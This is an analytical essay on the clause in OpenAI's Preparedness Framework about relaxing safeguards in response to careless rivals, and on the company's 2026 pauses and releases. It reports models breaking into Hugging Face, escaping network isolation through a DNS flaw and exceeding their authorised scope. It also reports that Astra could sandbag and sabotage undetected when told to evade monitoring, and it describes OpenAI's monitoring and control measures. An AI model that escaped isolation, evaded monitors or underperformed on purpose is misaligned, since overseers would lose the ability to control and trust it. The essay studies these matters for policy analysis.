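In the first payoff table, when OpenAI stays careful, a rival gets 4 by relaxing and 3 by staying careful too. If discovery cut the rival's payoff from relaxing to zero, relaxing would stop being worthwhile once the chance of discovery exceeded 25 per cent. If discovery only halved that payoff, the chance would have to exceed 50 per cent.

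Section 4.3 is poorly designed for this purpose, because OpenAI needn't name the rival or publish its comparison of the two companies' safeguards. OpenAI would probably attract most of the criticism, since it would be the one announcing lower standards.

OpenAI can also expose a careless rival without relaxing its own safeguards. For example, researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticised xAI over Grok 4's release, and within weeks xAI had added filters and published its results. The criticism may have helped, although xAI may have planned both steps anyway.

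Publicity also has a drawback, because if an announcement named the rival, attackers would learn whose model to use. It works better against a company that depends on cautious business customers than against one whose users want a model that refuses nothing.

### Influence between developers

The documented influence is from competitors to OpenAI. In footnotes to its 2025 framework, OpenAI wrote that its use of Capabilities Reports and Safeguards Reports "parallels" Anthropic's updated policy, and that Meta's framework partly informed its tests for a Tracked Category. Companies evidently read each other's safety policies and sometimes borrow from them.

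Anthropic's footnote and Google's warning both came before OpenAI's clause, so it can't have caused them. Either could have influenced OpenAI, though OpenAI doesn't credit them for the clause.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google may also have reached the same idea independently. All three faced the same growing field of competitors, and each had reason to want some flexibility if a less careful developer caught up.

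Timing alone can't distinguish between these explanations, even for policies written after April 2025. Google added its release test after OpenAI published its clause, but Google's policy already included related reasoning. It would be better evidence of influence if a competitor cited the clause, adopted its unusual promise to stay "more protective" than the other developer, or explained internally that OpenAI's exception made a similar one acceptable.

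### OpenAI's call for common standards

On 21 September 2026, OpenAI proposed another remedy for the pressure that the clause addresses. *Building standards for the next phase of AI* called for international standards on frontier AI, including common measurements and incident reporting "for better collective action". In a collective action problem, everyone would be better off if all cooperated, but each has a reason not to, as in the first payoff table.

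In *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards*, Constantin (2026) reports that the United States would lead the work on standards through its Center for AI Standards and Innovation and a network of AI safety institutes in other countries. The standards could cover how to measure progress towards AI that builds its own successors, when automated research should trigger immediate human review, and how to classify and report incidents.

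Business Today quotes OpenAI as saying that standards could set "agreed-upon baselines for the rigor of technical safeguards". The clause doesn't define "comparable safeguards", and such baselines would help because OpenAI could check a rival's safeguards against a baseline that neither company had written alone.

Each government would decide whether to make the proposed standards law, and they would not be licences or approval requirements. In the second payoff table, even voluntary standards could help, because they would give each developer more reason to expect the other to be careful. In the first table, a developer would still gain by ignoring them. With a penalty of more than one point for ignoring them, staying careful would give a developer a higher payoff whatever the other did.

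The proposal is aimed at governments more than companies. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει διεθνή πρότυπα ασφάλειας για τα προηγμένα μοντέλα AI* (2026), a Greek news report, describes the collective action problem as one of countries acting alone. Addressing competition between two American developers would also require domestic rules. Twelve days earlier, OpenAI's Lehane (2026) had called for mandatory national safety requirements in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, and said OpenAI would work with other laboratories on voluntary standards in the meantime.

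Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, wanted the national rules to cover only the few well-funded laboratories with the most capable systems. He argued that most open models don't compete at the frontier, and that safety rules for the frontier shouldn't become rules for open-weight models "by another name". There are good reasons to spare small developers the paperwork, but a model can be dangerous without being among the most capable, and an open-weight developer outside the rules could still trigger the clause by releasing one.

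OpenAI made the competitive argument more directly in November, in *People must remain in control of the future*. It proposed that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each new capability threshold, and argued that shared standards would keep more cautious developers from falling behind. For the first threshold, it wanted the test to focus on whether people can still monitor the model.

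Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants policies such as the Preparedness Framework to become widely mandated safety standards enforced by outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. If lawmakers copied the framework with Section 4.3 intact, a developer could cite a rival's violation as a legal reason to relax its own safeguards. If they left the section out, a developer would have to meet the standards even after a rival had broken the law.

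## What OpenAI has done since April 2025

As of 4 December 2026, there was no sign that OpenAI had publicly acknowledged an adjustment under the clause. In the twenty months since it wrote Section 4.3, OpenAI had delayed its own models several times and promised to rewrite the framework that contains the clause.

### No acknowledged adjustment

OpenAI published four posts about Astra and its safeguards between 7 August and 3 September 2026, and none of them mentions relaxing a requirement because of another developer. OpenAI's statement of 30 November, in which it discussed how little it knows about other laboratories' standards, doesn't mention this either. OpenAI's *Safety* page lists nine posts from 7 October to 9 November, and none of their titles announces an adjustment or a new framework.

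OpenAI probably hasn't used the clause, but the absence of an announcement in these posts doesn't prove it. The clause doesn't say where OpenAI must acknowledge using it, so one sentence in a long system card would be enough.

A relaxation might also show up as weaker safeguards from one model to the next, but OpenAI writes in *Path to Astra* that it has strengthened its cyber safeguards with each launch since February 2026. The post gives no similar history for its biology safeguards.

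Section 4.2 doesn't require OpenAI to announce when rivals have influenced a decision, so even a complete search for acknowledgments couldn't rule out such influence. The clearest known case of OpenAI giving weight to rivals' models is its August 2025 release of gpt-oss, when it had no High-level requirement to relax.

### Safeguards before a firm rating

OpenAI has sometimes prepared for a capability level before confirming that a model had reached it. In June 2025, as its models approached the High threshold in biology, OpenAI set out plans for stronger safeguards, more testing and additional security controls.

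OpenAI took a similar approach to cybersecurity. Coulton reported in *OpenAI* (Bloomberg, December 2025) that the company was assuming its new models could pose a "high" risk. It was training them to respond safely to harmful requests and planned an advisory council of experienced cyber defenders to work with its staff. In February 2026 it released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity.

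These safeguards seem to have followed from OpenAI's expectations about its own models. The framework requires safeguards only if a model crosses the High threshold, so treating a model as High without a firm finding is more cautious than OpenAI had to be. A company looking for ways to do less could have waited for that finding. Still, the decision is little evidence of how OpenAI would respond to a careless competitor, because OpenAI wasn't responding to one.

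### The August pauses

OpenAI wasn't monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Constantin reports that Jakub Pachocki said this was because OpenAI had underestimated what the model could do. The clause doesn't cover OpenAI's misjudgments about its own models.

Immediately after the break-in, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters on any job that could execute code or use tools to reach the internet. It soon restored code execution with tighter restrictions, then checked each job to decide whether it could resume.

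Astra caused the next interruption, the partial pause that OpenAI announced on 7 August after several days of internal tests and expert assessments.

On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. OpenAI attributed these pauses to the break-in and the early evidence about Astra, and told Axios and other reporters that the pauses were not simply a reaction to the break-in.

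OpenAI used the time partly to extend its monitoring. Under the new system, automated detectors check a model's internal activity as it produces each token, or piece of text. They pass anything suspicious to more powerful systems, which examine the model's reasoning and actions. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting a problem. If the model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes of the alert that it was a false alarm.

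OpenAI wrote that the stronger security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It gave a figure only for the computing overhead of the monitoring, and it didn't name any competitor that had gained from the delays.

### Releasing a Critical model

OpenAI rated Astra Critical on 1 September because of its test results. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unreported flaws. In a separate expert-led assessment, Astra built an attack that escaped a well-protected browser and ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file.

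OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards. It restarted the large training run on 28 August, under new safety and security requirements, but continued to hold back some smaller experimental runs. It released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after announcing that the model might be Critical.

Axios reported that a limited set of organisations would get GPT-6 Astra first, with paying ChatGPT customers and developers following "in the coming days" (*"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). OpenAI restricted the most advanced cybersecurity capabilities much more tightly, to a small group of testers, and planned to extend them later to more people working on defence. It acknowledged that these limits would also prevent some legitimate work by agencies and businesses trying to fix vulnerabilities (Axios, *OpenAI to limit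 access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, 2026).

In its published reasoning on Astra, OpenAI didn't argue that rivals' models made strong safeguards less useful. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), which summarises the Astra system card, and *Path to Astra* both compare the model only with OpenAI's own GPT-5.6 Sol.

| What OpenAI compared | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Share of requests refused in cyber jailbreak tests | 59% | 91.5% |
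| Tests in which the model tried to attack surrounding systems instead of doing its task, without production safeguards | 56% | None |
| Flags for more serious misbehaviour in a simulation of over 54,000 internal coding tasks | Baseline | About half as many |
| Ability to control what appears in its written reasoning | Lower | Higher |

The last row is bad news for safety because Astra is less likely than its predecessor to put incriminating information in its written reasoning, which OpenAI's monitors examine. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform, and sometimes carry out sabotage tasks, without being detected. OpenAI hasn't seen it hide messages in ordinary-looking text, and the company's other tests suggest that Astra is less likely to break security rules.

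Astra let through 8.5 per cent of the jailbreak requests, compared with 41 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, or about a fifth as many. But Astra is also better at hacking, and if each request that got through did five times as much harm, the better refusals would no longer make up for the greater capability. A higher refusal rate alone therefore can't show that Astra was safer. OpenAI has other protections, including separate classifiers and limits on access, so Astra wasn't necessarily more dangerous overall.

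None of these comparisons involves a competitor's safeguards, so none would meet the clause's protectiveness condition. OpenAI would need separate evidence before relaxing Astra's safeguards under the clause.

OpenAI will probably loosen some of Astra's safeguards even if it never uses the clause. It expected them to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately intended, and planned to reduce unnecessary interruptions and expand access. If experience shows that a filter mostly blocks legitimate defenders, OpenAI can relax it without using the clause. An outsider who later saw weaker safeguards would therefore need to find out why OpenAI had weakened them to know whether it had used the clause.

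### The September pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

On 20 September, a research model in training got past OpenAI's network isolation. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on OpenAI's November account of the incident, says the model gained limited internet access by exploiting a flaw in the configuration of DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days.

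The incident came 23 days after OpenAI restarted its large training run under the new requirements. In August the company said it had designed its new network controls so that one compromised component wouldn't by itself give unauthorised internet access. OpenAI was still introducing those controls at the time, so the September incident may have exposed an incomplete rollout, a faulty design or both. Either way, it gave OpenAI a strong safety reason to stop the run again.

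OpenAI later wrote that this pause came "at a real competitive cost", but didn't publish enough information to measure it. It also didn't say that competitors had paused at the same time.

OpenAI then shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Reuters (2026) in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*. In its 18 November post, OpenAI gave GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model it was holding back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

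OpenAI held back only part of the GPT-6.1 family. It published a safety report on GPT-6.1 Terra on 26 October and lists GPT-6.1 Sol among its latest models. The company therefore lost the benefit of releasing one strong model on schedule but still had newer products to offer.

### How much the delays reveal

These decisions are evidence against the strongest version of the critics' argument, that OpenAI always yields to competitive pressure. The company stopped valuable work without waiting for its rivals to do the same. Withholding GPT-6.1 Astra is perhaps the best example, because OpenAI acted on unsatisfactory test results before releasing the model to the public.

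The August and September pauses are weaker evidence of voluntary restraint. After a model has broken into another company, continuing as before could bring lawsuits, new regulation and the loss of customers. OpenAI also needed to repair its research systems to prevent another incident. A short pause may therefore have been in its commercial interest, even if it slowed progress somewhat.

California has judged the incidents much more harshly. In November the state sued OpenAI, and ITPro quotes its attorney general, Rob Bonta, as alleging that the company had a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". He called the Hugging Face break-in one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. These allegations have not been proven in court. If the state proves them, the pauses would look more like repairs after a long series of failures than signs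 of caution.

None of these events matched the situation the clause describes. Suppose a rival had released a model as capable as Astra in August with hardly any safeguards, and OpenAI's customers had started leaving for it. OpenAI would then have had to decide whether to keep its safeguards while losing business or try to show that relaxing them would add little risk. Its actual decisions concerned Astra's abilities and OpenAI's failures to contain its own models, so they don't show what it would have done under competitive pressure.

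Most of OpenAI's new training controls also protect against a model's own behaviour, so a competitor's weaker safeguards would give OpenAI little reason to drop them. OpenAI would be more likely to use the clause to relax misuse safeguards, such as refusals or identity checks.

### The unfinished rewrite

On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it would "evolve" the Preparedness Framework. Axios reported this as a rewrite of a document that mostly dates from 2023. This understates the April 2025 revision, in which OpenAI replaced the old release limits and added the clause. The Critical thresholds, however, do broadly date from the first version.

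OpenAI said the rewrite was meant to bring its new safeguards together across training and deployment, and to take better account of future models and the settings in which they operate. In the post, OpenAI didn't mention competitors' safeguards or say what would happen to Section 4.3. The rewrite therefore doesn't show that OpenAI had found a problem with the clause or wanted to make relaxing safeguards easier.

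In April 2025, OpenAI expected to finish the rewrite before it had a Critical model, though it made no firm promise. It didn't finish in time, so it had to decide which safeguards a Critical model needed, and whether they were good enough, under a framework that didn't list them. When OpenAI announced Astra's rating on 1 September, it still linked to the April 2025 announcement as its description of the framework.

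OpenAI's late-September proposal on safety cases, its term for structured safety documentation, didn't fill the gap. It covered only reinforcement learning, not the use or release of finished models. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* quotes the company as calling safety cases "an aspirational north star". OpenAI didn't make clear whether the framework it was writing to codify these practices would become part of the Preparedness Framework or remain separate.

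As of 4 December 2026, OpenAI had not published a later version of the Preparedness Framework, so Section 4.3 remained in the latest version as worded in April 2025. The *Frontier Governance Framework* had not replaced the Preparedness Framework, since OpenAI wrote there that the two "together describe OpenAI's practices".

OpenAI's practices now go beyond its published framework. In the 18 November post, OpenAI explains which protections it relies on at each stage from research to release. During research, it can't yet rely on the model's alignment, so it relies heavily on isolation and monitoring. It trains frontier models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models look for ways to escape the isolated systems.

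At the internal stage, employees can give models access to the wider internet, company messages and code. OpenAI then relies more on the model's alignment, on controls built into the surrounding system and on live monitoring. It has also built a tool called Control Room, which IT之家 reports can stop a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an instruction. OpenAI says its new requirements slow releases but give it more confidence to proceed.

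It isn't clear how the clause applies to these newer practices. The clause covers "the level of safeguards that we require", and OpenAI has described some of its new monitoring as required. If the clause covers that monitoring, OpenAI would have to meet the three conditions before dropping it because of a rival. But the April 2025 framework doesn't specify this monitoring system, so OpenAI could argue that it was only changing an internal procedure and had no duty under the clause to acknowledge the change.

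The new version could settle this by listing which safeguards OpenAI treats as requirements. It could also limit the clause to misuse safeguards.

OpenAI could remove Section 4.3, which critics would probably welcome. But if it left Section 4.2 unchanged, rivals' models could still influence its decisions, and OpenAI would have dropped its promises to announce a relaxation and to stay more protective than the rival.
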